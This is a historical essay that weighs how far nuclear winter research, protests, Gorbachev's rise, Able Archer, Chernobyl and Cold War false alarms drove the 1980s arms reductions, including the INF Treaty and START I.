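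Interest faded after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when university scientists began to model a war between India and Pakistan. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that some of the same scientists calculated that a war between Russia and the United States, even with much smaller arsenals than in the 1980s, could still cool the world as much as the last ice age did. It also reports that in 2018 researchers at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, disputed the results for India and Pakistan because they disagreed about how much soot the fires would produce.

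The most recent official review is the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested. It covers four kinds of war, from a single explosion to large exchanges. According to Ross, the committee found that studies largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole world substantially, but disagree about whether that much soot would get there. The committee largely avoided saying which studies were more credible, and at the launch the National Academies advised paying less attention to extreme cases (Salem, 2025, *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*). A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war is expected to publish its study in 2027.

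Ross observes that university scientists have generally predicted severe cooling while weapons laboratories have doubted it, and he attributes the split to the laboratories' stake in nuclear weapons. Livermore's internal 1983 study does not fit this pattern well, and people with a stake in the answer can still be right. Ross also makes a more practical complaint, that the laboratories do not collaborate with the university scientists. The two sides disagree mainly about how cities burn, and they could settle at least part of this disagreement by agreeing on experiments in advance.

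### Sagan's threshold

The research suggested that a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 large explosions on the ground, could trigger a climatic disaster. Sagan thought it was obvious that governments should therefore reduce their arsenals until such a disaster was impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 long-range warheads between them, so he was asking them to keep only a small percentage.

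He also argued that nuclear winter made even an unanswered surprise attack self-defeating, which scientists later called "self-assured destruction".

One objection is that there may be no threshold number of warheads that separates a safe arsenal from a dangerous one, because the smoke depends on which targets burn, how much fuel they contain and the time of year. If Thompson and Schneider were right that the damage increases gradually, fewer weapons would still be better, but climate scientists could not say how many were acceptable.

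Smaller arsenals might also be aimed at cities, which would produce the most smoke. A government with 10,000 warheads can plan to attack missile silos and airfields, but one with 300 cannot hope to destroy the other side's forces and may threaten its cities instead. In Sagan's own 100-megaton scenario, attacks on cities were enough to cause a nuclear winter. Moderate cuts might therefore do little to prevent one, while very deep cuts would make cheating more rewarding, because a few hundred hidden warheads would matter far more to a country that had kept only a few hundred itself.

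Some officials preferred to change the weapons and targets. According to *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict* (Malhotra and Jaworek, 2023), J. J. Gertler, an analyst at RAND, proposed in January 1985 that the United States avoid hitting cities and forests and use smaller, more accurate warheads. This would reduce the smoke without requiring Soviet agreement. But Sagan had pointed out that many military headquarters, factories and transport centres are in or near cities, so attacking them can set a city on fire even if its people are not the target.

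Gertler also worried about deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate. The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons if necessary to defend Western Europe against the larger Soviet army. If a nuclear war would freeze the United States too, Soviet leaders might stop believing that promise and risk an invasion. Sagan's argument makes a nuclear attack less attractive, but it also makes the threat of a nuclear response less believable. Whether that makes war less likely overall depends on how much the threat was helping to prevent war.

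Sagan's case for caution does not depend on an exact threshold. He acknowledged the uncertainties but thought the stakes were too high to wait for them to be resolved. Someone who put the chance of a severe nuclear winter at only one in five would still have good reason to want fewer weapons, but less reason to insist on Sagan's threshold.

### From a Pentagon briefing to missile defence

Pentagon specialists took the research seriously. Weinberger's adviser on nuclear weapons said the department and scientists generally should be "a bit chagrined" at having missed the effects of smoke. In February 1984, Lunn's *Global Effects of Nuclear War* warned of "serious potential for severe consequences" for weather and climate. It was a set of briefing slides for the Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons. Lunn also noted "very large uncertainties" and said research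 would reduce them but not solve every problem.

Research funding was small compared with the danger scientists had warned of. Lunn's agency planned to spend $1 million to $2 million on nuclear winter research in 1985. A committee of several agencies considered a programme of $50 million over five years, but Burr writes that the agencies cut it to a few million dollars in new spending. GAO's *Nuclear Winter*, a 1986 report by Congress's audit office, called the theory plausible and found that research had revealed little about how smoke from a nuclear war would affect sunlight. It also discussed the funding openly, which annoyed White House officials.

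Ronald Reagan seemed to accept the theory of nuclear winter. On 11 February 1985 he said that "a great many reputable scientists" were warning that nobody would win a nuclear war, because it would wipe out the Earth as people knew it. He recalled the cold and famine that followed the Tambora eruption and asked what a full nuclear exchange would do if one volcano could do that. But he had offered to eliminate medium-range missiles in 1981 and announced his missile defence programme in March 1983, so the theory did not prompt either policy. Malhotra and Jaworek treat his 1985 joint statement with Gorbachev that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" as a change of course, but Reagan had said much the same in April 1982.

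Congress had ordered Weinberger to assess what nuclear winter meant for American policy. He replied in March 1985 that the possibility only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, and that the United States was already doing so. His policy conclusions were more one-sided than his summary of the science, which was reasonable. In it he quoted a Pentagon advisory panel that thought the possibility of no lasting effect on the climate was as hard to rule out as months of freezing temperatures.

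Weinberger argued that the United States should keep modernising its weapons because newer ones were more accurate and could therefore be less powerful. He said this and other changes had reduced the total explosive power of the American stockpile by nearly three quarters over about 20 years. He opposed a freeze on new weapons for the same reason, saying it would keep older and dirtier ones in service. He also denied that the United States deliberately targeted civilians.

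Weinberger partly agreed with Sagan about arms control. The United States was proposing a limit of 5,000 missile warheads on each side, a cut of about a third, and Weinberger doubted that any reduction the rivals could soon agree on would do much to reduce the consequences of a large war. Sagan concluded that much deeper cuts were needed, while Weinberger favoured Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative as the solution. He wrote that even a simple missile defence might do more to protect the climate than any cuts Moscow was likely to accept.

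The argument for missile defence had a large gap, because an American shield would do nothing about the smoke from Soviet cities that American warheads had set on fire. The shield would also have to work extremely well. If it stopped 90 percent of about 10,000 long-range Soviet warheads, about 1,000 would get through, the same number as in Sagan's 100-megaton war, though not all of them would hit cities. Weinberger treated the uncertainty about nuclear winter as a reason not to change policy, but he did not apply the same standard to missile defence, even though the shield did not exist.

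Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, called the report "mostly mush", and Congress asked for a fuller one. In March 1986 the Pentagon repeated that existing policy was sound, relying partly on Teller's criticisms. But the Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* says that outside consultants had given the Defense Nuclear Agency an analysis that questioned whether civil defence plans could cope with the long aftermath and raised doubts about strategy and targeting. A spokesman for the agency that ran civil defence admitted that it had not studied the long-range implications.

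Malhotra and Jaworek find that nuclear winter research had no evident effect on American plans for using nuclear weapons, then or since. War plans are secret, so outsiders could have missed an effect. But the public record suggests that officials learned about a new danger and fitted it into their existing policies. They could do this easily because nuclear winter was a forecast, and no event forced them to decide.

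### What did Soviet leaders believe?

Soviet officials often talked about nuclear winter in public, but this is weak evidence of what they believed, because the theory was useful propaganda against an American government that was putting new missiles in Europe. Weinberger complained that it was hard to tell Soviet scientists from propagandists. He also said the Soviets had ignored an American request for data from their nuclear tests and large fires that would have helped reduce the uncertainties. He had his own reasons to dismiss their work, but people who feared nuclear winter would normally want better data on it.

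American intelligence analysts based *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) on Soviet publications, foreign news reports and the debriefing of a scientist who had recently defected. They thought they understood the Soviet research fairly well but wrote that Soviet leaders' private perceptions "are not known". Burr adds that the CIA considered the research derivative and did not expect it to affect high-level policy.

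These assessments provide little evidence about Gorbachev, because the analysts finished theirs three months before he took power and Weinberger's report came out the month he did. They describe what outsiders could see of his predecessors, most of whom were old and unlikely to rethink Soviet strategy whatever the climate models showed.

In a 2000 interview with the American journalist Mark Hertsgaard, Gorbachev said that the nuclear winter models made by American and Russian scientists had been a great stimulus to act. In Retro Report's film, the physicist Frank von Hippel says Gorbachev testified that nuclear winter had increased his concern about nuclear war and the arms race. Von Hippel's 2026 history of the period does not mention nuclear winter.

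The claim is believable. Gorbachev knew his own motives better than anyone else, and the finding had an obvious way to reach him through the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov. Sagan thanked Velikhov, among others, for organising the Soviet calculations, and Velikhov went on to advise Gorbachev. But Gorbachev was speaking about 15 years afterwards, when he led an environmental organisation, Green Cross International. The memory that scientists' warnings about the planet had moved him suited both that work and his reputation.

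We also cannot compare Gorbachev before and after he learned of nuclear winter, as we can Khrushchev before and after the missile crisis. Gorbachev was a new leader, and there is no record of him refusing limits on nuclear weapons before the theory appeared and then accepting them because of it. Ross writes that Gorbachev took nuclear winter far more seriously than the Reagan administration did, but cites no document for this. A note from a Politburo meeting in which Gorbachev used nuclear winter to defend a concession would be much better evidence than an interview.

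### Did it end the arms race?

The climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues traced the end of the arms race to the public debate over nuclear winter. They pointed out that the number of warheads began to fall steeply about five years before the Soviet Union dissolved, so its collapse could not have started the decline. Sovietologist (2008), in *Did Nuclear Winter End the Arms Race?*, a post on a blog about Soviet history, calls their account one of the least plausible explanations for the end of the Cold War. The blogger writes that scientists had warned since the 1940s that nuclear war would be a disaster, so it is unclear why this warning would have succeeded where others had not. The blogger had also seen no evidence that the theory ever influenced Soviet nuclear strategy.

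Robock and his colleagues are right about the order of events, but the dates fit Gorbachev's arrival better than they fit the nuclear winter research. The combined stockpile kept growing for about three years after the TTAPS article and peaked in 1986, a year after Gorbachev took office. The American stockpile had been below its peak since the 1960s, so the important change in 1986 was the end of Soviet growth.

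The historian Paul Rubinson makes a more modest case. He argues that other historians have been too quick to dismiss nuclear winter as a political campaign, and that it influenced the American debate over nuclear weapons and drew a response in the Soviet Union. There is good evidence for its influence on the American debate. Congress demanded two reports, and Sagan's fame helped the movement for a nuclear freeze. Malhotra and Jaworek also describe how NATO, after a Pentagon briefing, stopped funding research on the effects of nuclear war and gave a platform to scientists who played down those effects. NATO evidently thought the theory could damage public support for its policies.

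Rubinson and the sceptics can both be right, because a theory can change a public argument without changing military strategy. The treaties show little sign that the changed argument led to any limits. The INF Treaty followed an offer Reagan made in 1981, and START I still allowed each side many times more long-range warheads than Sagan thought safe. Negotiators trying to prevent a climatic disaster would have aimed for far lower numbers.

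Nuclear winter research could still have helped by making Gorbachev more willing to give up weapons, whichever ones the negotiators chose. If even a successful attack would ruin the attacker's harvests, he had less to fear from falling behind in warheads. Any such effect was probably small, and the evidence for it is mostly his own statements.

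## What else drove the arms reductions of the 1980s?

Nuclear winter research left so little trace on the treaties that their main causes must lie elsewhere. Possible causes from the years before the INF Treaty include huge protests against new American missiles in Europe, a Soviet aircraft alert during a NATO exercise, the Chernobyl reactor explosion, and Gorbachev's rise to power. These explanations are easier to judge against particular decisions than against "the end of the arms race". Three decisions mattered most: Reagan's change of tone in January 1984, Gorbachev's proposal in January 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons, and his agreement in February 1987 to a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

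### From Reykjavik to START I

On 15 September 1986 Gorbachev sent Reagan a letter, since published by the National Security Archive, proposing that they meet soon in Iceland or London. They met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. Gorbachev was willing to make deep cuts if the United States promised not to test weapons for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's missile defence programme, in space for at least ten years. Reagan told him that Americans "would cheer if we got rid of the missiles", but he refused to limit SDI. Gorbachev would not settle the other questions without that limit, so they left without an agreement.

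Four months later, Gorbachev dropped the condition for intermediate-range missiles. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It was the first treaty to require the two countries to destroy weapons they already had, according to the State Department's history *Milestones*. Crews blew up some of the missiles and cut others in half. FAS counted 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones eliminated by May 1991.

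The inspections were a bigger break with the past. In 1963 the two sides could not agree on whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. Under the 1987 treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019), each side could visit the other's bases to count its missiles, make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and monitor certain missile factories. American inspectors began watching the destruction of Soviet missiles in August 1988, and the Americans escorted 270 foreign inspection teams around their own sites, according to FAS. These inspectors went only to sites named in advance, which was less intrusive than searching for the source of a suspicious tremor, though Khrushchev would still have called it spying. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in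 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

START I, which Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed in July 1991, gave each side until 2001 to come down to 6,000 long-range warheads. It also limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. The warhead limit required the United States to cut its 1985 level by about half. The Americans refused to include nuclear cruise missiles carried at sea. They promised separately to deploy no more than 880, but von Hippel notes that nobody could verify this.

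Von Hippel estimates that the two countries' total stockpile fell from about 60,000 warheads in 1986 to about 8,000 in 2018. The treaties explain only part of the early fall. By Norris and Kristensen's figures, the two arsenals shrank by about 17,000 warheads between 1986 and 1991, before START I took effect. The INF Treaty would account for less than half of that even if every missile destroyed under it had carried three warheads, and most carried one. Both governments were presumably also retiring old weapons they no longer wanted.

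Some of the fastest cuts came without a treaty. In September 1991 Bush began withdrawing more than 3,000 short-range American weapons from allied countries because he was worried about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons as the Soviet state fell apart. Gorbachev responded by removing nuclear weapons from the Soviet army, though he kept about 3,500 short-range warheads for other forces.

### What the dates can rule out

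| Possible cause | When | Before January 1984? | Before January 1986? | Before February 1987? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet economic slowdown | By the early 1980s | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mass protest in the West | By 1981 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reagan's public warnings about nuclear war | By April 1982 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear winter research | June 1982 to December 1983 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reagan's viewing of *The Day After* | By 10 October 1983 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
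| Able Archer exercise | 7–11 November 1983 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New American missiles in Europe | From late 1983 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gorbachev's leadership | From March 1985 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chernobyl accident | 26 April 1986 | No | No | Yes |

Gorbachev took power too late to explain Reagan's speech, and Chernobyl happened too late to explain either the speech or the abolition proposal. The other possible causes all came early enough to have influenced all three decisions. But anyone who credits an older cause, such as protest or a weak economy, with the INF Treaty has to explain why the treaty took until 1987. It therefore helps to ask what had changed shortly before each decision.

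### Why did Reagan change his tone?

In March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". On 16 January 1984 he said that the two countries had common interests, above all in avoiding war and reducing arms, and that he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms".

One popular explanation is that he had just learned how close the world had come to war. That autumn was certainly tense. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people. In November NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that the KGB had feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack.

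Historians disagree about how alarmed Moscow was. The National Security Archive points to a 1989 report by Leonard Perroots, who headed intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe during Able Archer. Perroots wrote that a Soviet air army had issued an alert that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He had advised against raising the alert level of American forces in response, and he later wondered what would have happened if it had been raised. His report led a presidential advisory board to investigate. In 1990 the board said it had little doubt that the Soviets were "genuinely worried by Able Archer". A Soviet General Staff article from February 1984 also said that NATO's exercises had become hard to tell from preparations for an attack.

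In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles (2020) uses East European archives and interviews with former Soviet officials to argue that Soviet leaders never expected an attack. Czechoslovak military intelligence wrote little more than a page on the Able Archer exercise. The Politburo, the committee that ran the Soviet Union, met on 15 and 24 November and spent most of its time on domestic business. The KGB's project to use computers to detect a surprise attack, which supposedly raised the alarm, was still at the research stage, and the KGB did not settle its list of warning signs until 1986. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons, which would be odd if Moscow feared a real strike.

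Miles is convincing about the Politburo but less so about the air force units in East Germany and Poland. Officers there could have been frightened even if their leaders were not, and many of the military and KGB records remain closed. A mistake by those officers might have been dangerous, but there is no good evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering an attack.

Reagan's change of tone depended on what he believed about Soviet fear, whether or not he was right. On 18 November, a week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them it had no intention of doing so. He didn't mention Able Archer in the entry. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, remembered him reacting less sympathetically to Gordievsky's reports, thinking that the Soviets were either paranoid or pretending to be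 afraid and that he should not let it influence him. The diary is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time, and it suggests that Soviet fear in general made him want to reassure Moscow. The alarming account of Able Archer reached officials years later, and in May 1984 American intelligence was still advising that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war.

The film *The Day After*, which shows Soviet nuclear weapons destroying Lawrence, Kansas, may also have strengthened Reagan's feelings about nuclear war, but he had them before he saw it. He wrote in his diary on 10 October 1983 that the film had left him "greatly depressed". He had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won, and even his "evil empire" speech had called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons.

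The historian Lawrence Wittner, writing in Boston Review, gives most of the credit to the peace movement. When Reagan took office, his administration had little interest in arms control. Large demonstrations then took place across Western Europe, and Americans campaigned to freeze the production of nuclear weapons. Officials took the protests seriously enough that McFarlane ran an interagency group whose members had to make speeches around the country against the freeze. The administration also wanted 200 MX missiles, which were large new land-based weapons, but Congress would pay for only 50. McFarlane recalled that to get the money "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name".

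Wittner's case is good for the January speech. Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, had warned him that European governments could not withstand the protests unless Washington made reasonable offers. The speech also came in an election year, and one of Reagan's strategists thought that public fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability". But Jack Matlock, who wrote the speech, heard when he joined the White House staff some months earlier that the president had decided it was time to negotiate, so the decision probably came before Able Archer.

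However, the movement did not win a freeze, and the first new American missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983 despite the demonstrations. The speech changed only Reagan's tone, as he had not accepted any Soviet terms. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was dying, and nobody in Moscow took up the offer for more than a year.

### Why did Gorbachev propose to abolish nuclear weapons?

In January 1986, Gorbachev proposed that the two rivals halve the nuclear weapons that could reach each other's territory, remove their medium-range missiles from Europe and stop nuclear testing. All countries would then give up their nuclear weapons by 2000. The director of the American disarmament agency dismissed the plan as "largely propaganda", but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive. Shultz told his sceptical staff to work out what a world without nuclear weapons would mean, because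 the president wanted one.

By then Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for ten months. His predecessors had known that they faced the same weak economy and the same danger of nuclear war. In November 1982 Andropov told Vice President Bush that the result could only be "catastrophe" if the two governments did not behave sensibly. The next summer he told Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the test ban, that war might come through miscalculation, a danger he called the two countries' "common foe". Despite this fear, he did not accept Reagan's offer on missiles in Europe.

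Economic strain is one explanation for the reductions, and Gorbachev's own words support it. On 8 October 1986, just before Reykjavik, he told the Politburo that "the arms race is overloading our economy" and that if the Americans forced another one on them, "we will be finished". These quotations come from National Review, which took them from the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. But six days later he told the Politburo that the Americans were mistaken to think they could exhaust the Soviet Union, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. *Arms Control or Bust for Soviets?* (Conine, 1986), a Los Angeles Times article, reports that he said much the same in public.

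Gorbachev had a reason to exaggerate on both occasions. Before the summit he was trying to persuade the Politburo to make concessions, and afterwards he was explaining why he had come home without a deal. The first statement is more revealing, because he was admitting weakness to colleagues who could hold it against him. He probably did want to spend less on weapons. But economic strain explains his desire for calmer relations better than it explains the terms of the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union had already paid for most of the missiles it destroyed, so scrapping them did little to relieve the budget.

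The effect of American military pressure, which many conservatives credit, is harder to separate from that of the economy. During his 1992 campaign Bush said, "We said 'peace through strength,' and it worked." In 1981 the Soviet Union refused to give up existing missiles in return for the United States giving up missiles it had not yet built. It agreed only after the American missiles were in Europe, including the Pershing II, which one Soviet general compared to a cocked pistol at Moscow's temple. In the Politburo discussion of October 1986, Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, admitted that deploying the SS-20, which the new American missiles were meant to offset, had been "a major error". He could hardly have said so if NATO had failed to respond.

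This is good evidence that the new missiles gave the United States something to trade, but much weaker evidence that the wider American build-up forced Moscow to give in. Gorbachev, his aide Anatoly Chernyaev and the ambassador Dobrynin all denied that American strength had overawed them, though they would have been reluctant to admit it if it had. SDI fits this explanation even less well. Talks on long-range weapons stalled after Reagan announced it, and the two leaders left Reykjavik without an agreement because of it. Gorbachev's scientific advisers Yevgeny Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev told him that the Soviet Union could defeat such a defence far more cheaply than the Americans could build it. If he believed them, SDI gave him less reason to make concessions.

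The biggest change between 1983 and 1986 was the arrival of a Soviet leader, Gorbachev, who thought differently about how much military strength the country needed. He told the Politburo in October 1986 that they could no longer treat security "from a purely arithmetical standpoint", meaning that the Soviet Union did not have to match every weapon its rivals had. According to an account published by the Hoover Institution, he and Chernyaev were also willing to overrule powerful Soviet institutions when they prepared his position for Reykjavik. The economy was one of the causes of Gorbachev's new thinking, but his predecessors had not drawn the same conclusion from it.

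### Why did he accept a separate treaty?

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev would not sign an agreement on intermediate-range missiles without a limit on SDI, but by the end of February 1987 he was willing to. In those four months, neither the Soviet economy nor the number of American missiles changed much, and the two countries did not come close to war again.

On 26 April 1986, about six months before the Reykjavik summit, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned, and the wind carried radioactive material across Europe. In a television address on 14 May, Gorbachev said that the accident showed what a disaster nuclear war would be, and he extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear tests. Soviet leaders had now seen for themselves how hard it was to cope with radioactive contamination from a single site, even in peacetime. As in 1963, they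 could measure the fallout instead of relying only on forecasts.

Chernobyl probably made an impression on Gorbachev. But he had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons and stopped Soviet tests before the accident, and he still held out over SDI the October after it. Chernobyl may have made him more determined, and the embarrassment over Soviet secrecy may have made inspections easier to accept. But the accident does not explain why he gave way the following February, and von Hippel doesn't mention it in his history of the cuts.

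Three things did change that winter, starting with the argument about SDI in Moscow. Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, returned from internal exile. At a conference in February 1987 he called SDI "a Maginot Line in space", after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. If he was right, Moscow did not need a treaty to protect itself from SDI.

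Von Hippel took part in the scientific exchanges he describes. He and another American, Jeremy Stone, visited Sakharov at his flat the night before the speech, and Stone predicted that SDI would collapse without any help from Moscow. The KGB recorded the conversation and translated it for Gorbachev. Von Hippel is therefore an unusually good witness to what Gorbachev could have heard, but he also has a reason to think that such conversations mattered. Velikhov and Sagdeev had been making a similar case for some time, so Sakharov probably strengthened an argument that Gorbachev already knew well.

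The second was advice about American politics. That February a group of prominent Americans, including the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, visited Moscow. On the 25th Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a long memorandum about their visit. The National Security Archive (2019) considers this memorandum the most powerful argument for separating the missiles in Europe from the other issues.

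The third was the failure at Reykjavik, which left Gorbachev looking for another way to show progress. The Politburo discussed a separate treaty the day after Yakovlev sent his memorandum. Yegor Ligachev, a senior member more conservative than Gorbachev, said that cutting the medium-range missiles would not weaken Soviet defences and would "win a lot in public opinion", according to notes published by the National Security Archive. Gorbachev told his colleagues that the offer would be their response "to the state of public opinion around the world".

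Wittner takes this as evidence that the peace movement succeeded, and adds that antinuclear activists had advised Gorbachev to make the offer. But Soviet leaders had long courted Western opinion, usually to divide NATO, so Gorbachev's words do not show that he shared the protesters' aims. Ligachev seems to have been weighing the political advantage.

The protests had more influence in Washington in 1981, when Reagan's officials designed his offer on missiles in Europe largely to calm European voters. A State Department official joked to one of the protest leaders that "we got the idea from your banners". Thomas Graham, an arms control official at the time, said that the administration made the offer to ensure that the talks would fail and the deployment could go ahead. Others denied this, but Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, admitted that she had supported the offer hoping that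 Moscow would never accept it.

The protesters had helped bring about an offer that many officials did not expect to have to honour. The offer still stood when Gorbachev accepted the principle, and Washington could not easily back out. Shultz wrote that abandoning it then would have been "political dynamite".

Gorbachev still had to make concessions to get the treaty. Later in 1987 he agreed to destroy the Oka, a newly deployed missile that the Americans wanted to include, according to History News Network. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, count it among the Soviet military's most advanced systems. He could have stopped short of this concession if he had only wanted good publicity.

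### How much of this was fear?

Fear of nuclear war was part of all these decisions, but it was also present in years without agreements, so it does not explain their timing well. In 1982, for example, Andropov and Reagan both warned of catastrophe, but neither accepted the other's terms. In 1963 the two leaders who had been frightened by the missile crisis changed their own positions, whereas the largest change in Soviet policy in the 1980s came when a new leader took power.

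Fear had its clearest effect through voters. It drove the protests of 1981 and 1982, which led to the American offer on European missiles and helped limit the number of MX missiles. Without that pressure, Reagan's government might not have made an offer that Gorbachev could accept, so fear contributed substantially to the INF Treaty. It contributed less to START I, where the hardest disputes were over missile defence and which weapons to count. The withdrawals of 1991 are the clearest case of leaders acting on a danger, but Bush was worried about loss of control over Soviet weapons rather than about war.

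Research on nuclear winter explains little of this. The protests were already large, and Reagan had already made his offer, before the first article on smoke appeared in June 1982. Officials could also imagine the worst without climate models. In November 1980, a Czechoslovak diplomat wrote in an internal memorandum that confrontation could end in "the extinction of mankind as a species".

Andy Revkin, a journalist who reported on nuclear winter in the 1980s, told The World that Gorbachev "embraced" the theory while Reagan "talked about it a little bit". Revkin thought it gave leaders another reason to believe that nobody could win a nuclear war. That seems about right, but both men also had other reasons to believe this. It is hard to imagine an INF Treaty in 1987 without Gorbachev, but there is no obvious reason why either treaty would have come later or had different terms if the climate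 research had not been done.

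## Why did other close calls bring little or no restraint?

No limit on weapons can be traced to several of the Cold War's close calls, so studying only those that ended in agreements exaggerates how much danger teaches restraint. In October 1973 the United States put its forces on worldwide alert. In 1979 and 1980 American computers falsely reported Soviet missile attacks, and in September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American one. The rivals signed their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, almost ten years after the Cuban missile crisis, with no new scare to push them.

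### The alert of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The superpowers sponsored a ceasefire, but Israeli forces kept advancing and cut off Egypt's Third Army. Brezhnev protested over the hotline, according to the National Security Archive, and on 24 October he wrote to Nixon that Moscow might have to act alone.

Henry Kissinger, by then both secretary of state and national security adviser, said he tried to reach Nixon at 9:50 that evening. Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff, told Kissinger the president had gone to bed, and refused to wake him. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* recounts that the National Security Council began meeting at 10:40 without the president or a vice president, and decided at about 11:30 to move to DEFCON 3, the highest state of readiness in peacetime. Kissinger and James Schlesinger, the defence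 secretary, wanted to deter the Soviet Union from sending troops.

Both governments knew about this danger almost at once, because the Americans meant Moscow to notice the alert. The press also reported the alert, and the New York Times explained what a DEFCON was. NATO allies complained that nobody had warned them. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's meetings during the war, later wrote that its members were baffled by the alert and chose not to answer with one of their own.

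It is still unclear how much the Americans had to fear. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, argues that the Soviet behaviour Washington had long seen as aggression was "simply a case of bad crisis management". But according to JTA, a Jewish news agency, declassified CIA papers indicate that American intelligence thought a Soviet nuclear shipment was heading to Egypt. If the officials at the meeting believed that, they had a better reason for the alert than Brezhnev's letter alone.

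The main result was diplomatic. The National Security Archive credits the war, including the threat of a superpower confrontation, with drawing the United States into a central role between Israel and the Arab states. In 1974 the rivals agreed to cap the size of underground tests and settled the outline of another missile treaty. But those agreements grew out of older negotiations, and there is little sign that the alert changed either side's terms.

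A promise to consult had not helped much either. In June 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev had signed an agreement to consult urgently if a risk of nuclear war arose. Four months later, American officials raised the alert before they answered Brezhnev's letter. Soviet troops stayed out of Egypt, so the officials could conclude that firmness had worked. But if Israelyan was right about the mood in the Politburo, Soviet leaders may have had no plan to send troops.

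### Computers that reported an attack

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Test software simulating an attack had somehow got into the live display, and the same picture appeared at the bomber and missile headquarters and at the Pentagon's command centre. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though he was not aboard. The satellites and radars had detected no launches. NORAD's commander later admitted that the failure could not be reproduced exactly.

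NORAD officers told Senator Gary Hart afterwards that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. That is hard to reconcile with the National Security Archive's later finding that, eight minutes into the episode, NORAD had concluded an attack was under way.

The best-known story from these alarms concerns Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, who worked for him and later ran the CIA, wrote that Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The incident is usually dated to November 1979, but Kimball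 (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Odom's remark that he listened in on that night's warning conference and found it "eerie" fits the June date better.

American newspapers reported the November false alarm within two days. Officials told the New York Times that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify senior leaders, which alarmed Brezhnev even more. On 14 November he wrote secretly to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and that there should be no errors in such matters.

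Brezhnev had raised a shared danger directly with the American president, and the two countries already had rules to build on. In 1971 they had promised to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war, and in 1976 they had agreed on a format for urgent messages about nuclear incidents. But the Pentagon and Brzezinski took charge of the reply, which called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that American forces were under reliable control. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply "gratuitously insulting". He had also warned that false alerts were not rare and that his colleagues were complacent about them. A mid-level official delivered the reply on 4 December.

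The Americans had reason to be defensive. NATO was about to decide whether to accept new American missiles in Europe, and the State Department expected Moscow to use the incident to cast doubt on American control of nuclear weapons. Discussing the error honestly would have been politically damaging, whatever Brezhnev's motives were.

Three more false alerts followed in 1980, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent computer chip. NORAD's routine messages reported "000" missiles, but the fault replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so headquarters received reports of 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. On 6 June the computers produced almost the same warning. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, says that the response did not include another high-level conference, although some crews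 again started their engines.

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that another malfunction might cause another alert. He also assured Carter that because people checked the machines, there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". When Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, raised the alerts on 16 June, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie gave him much the same answer.

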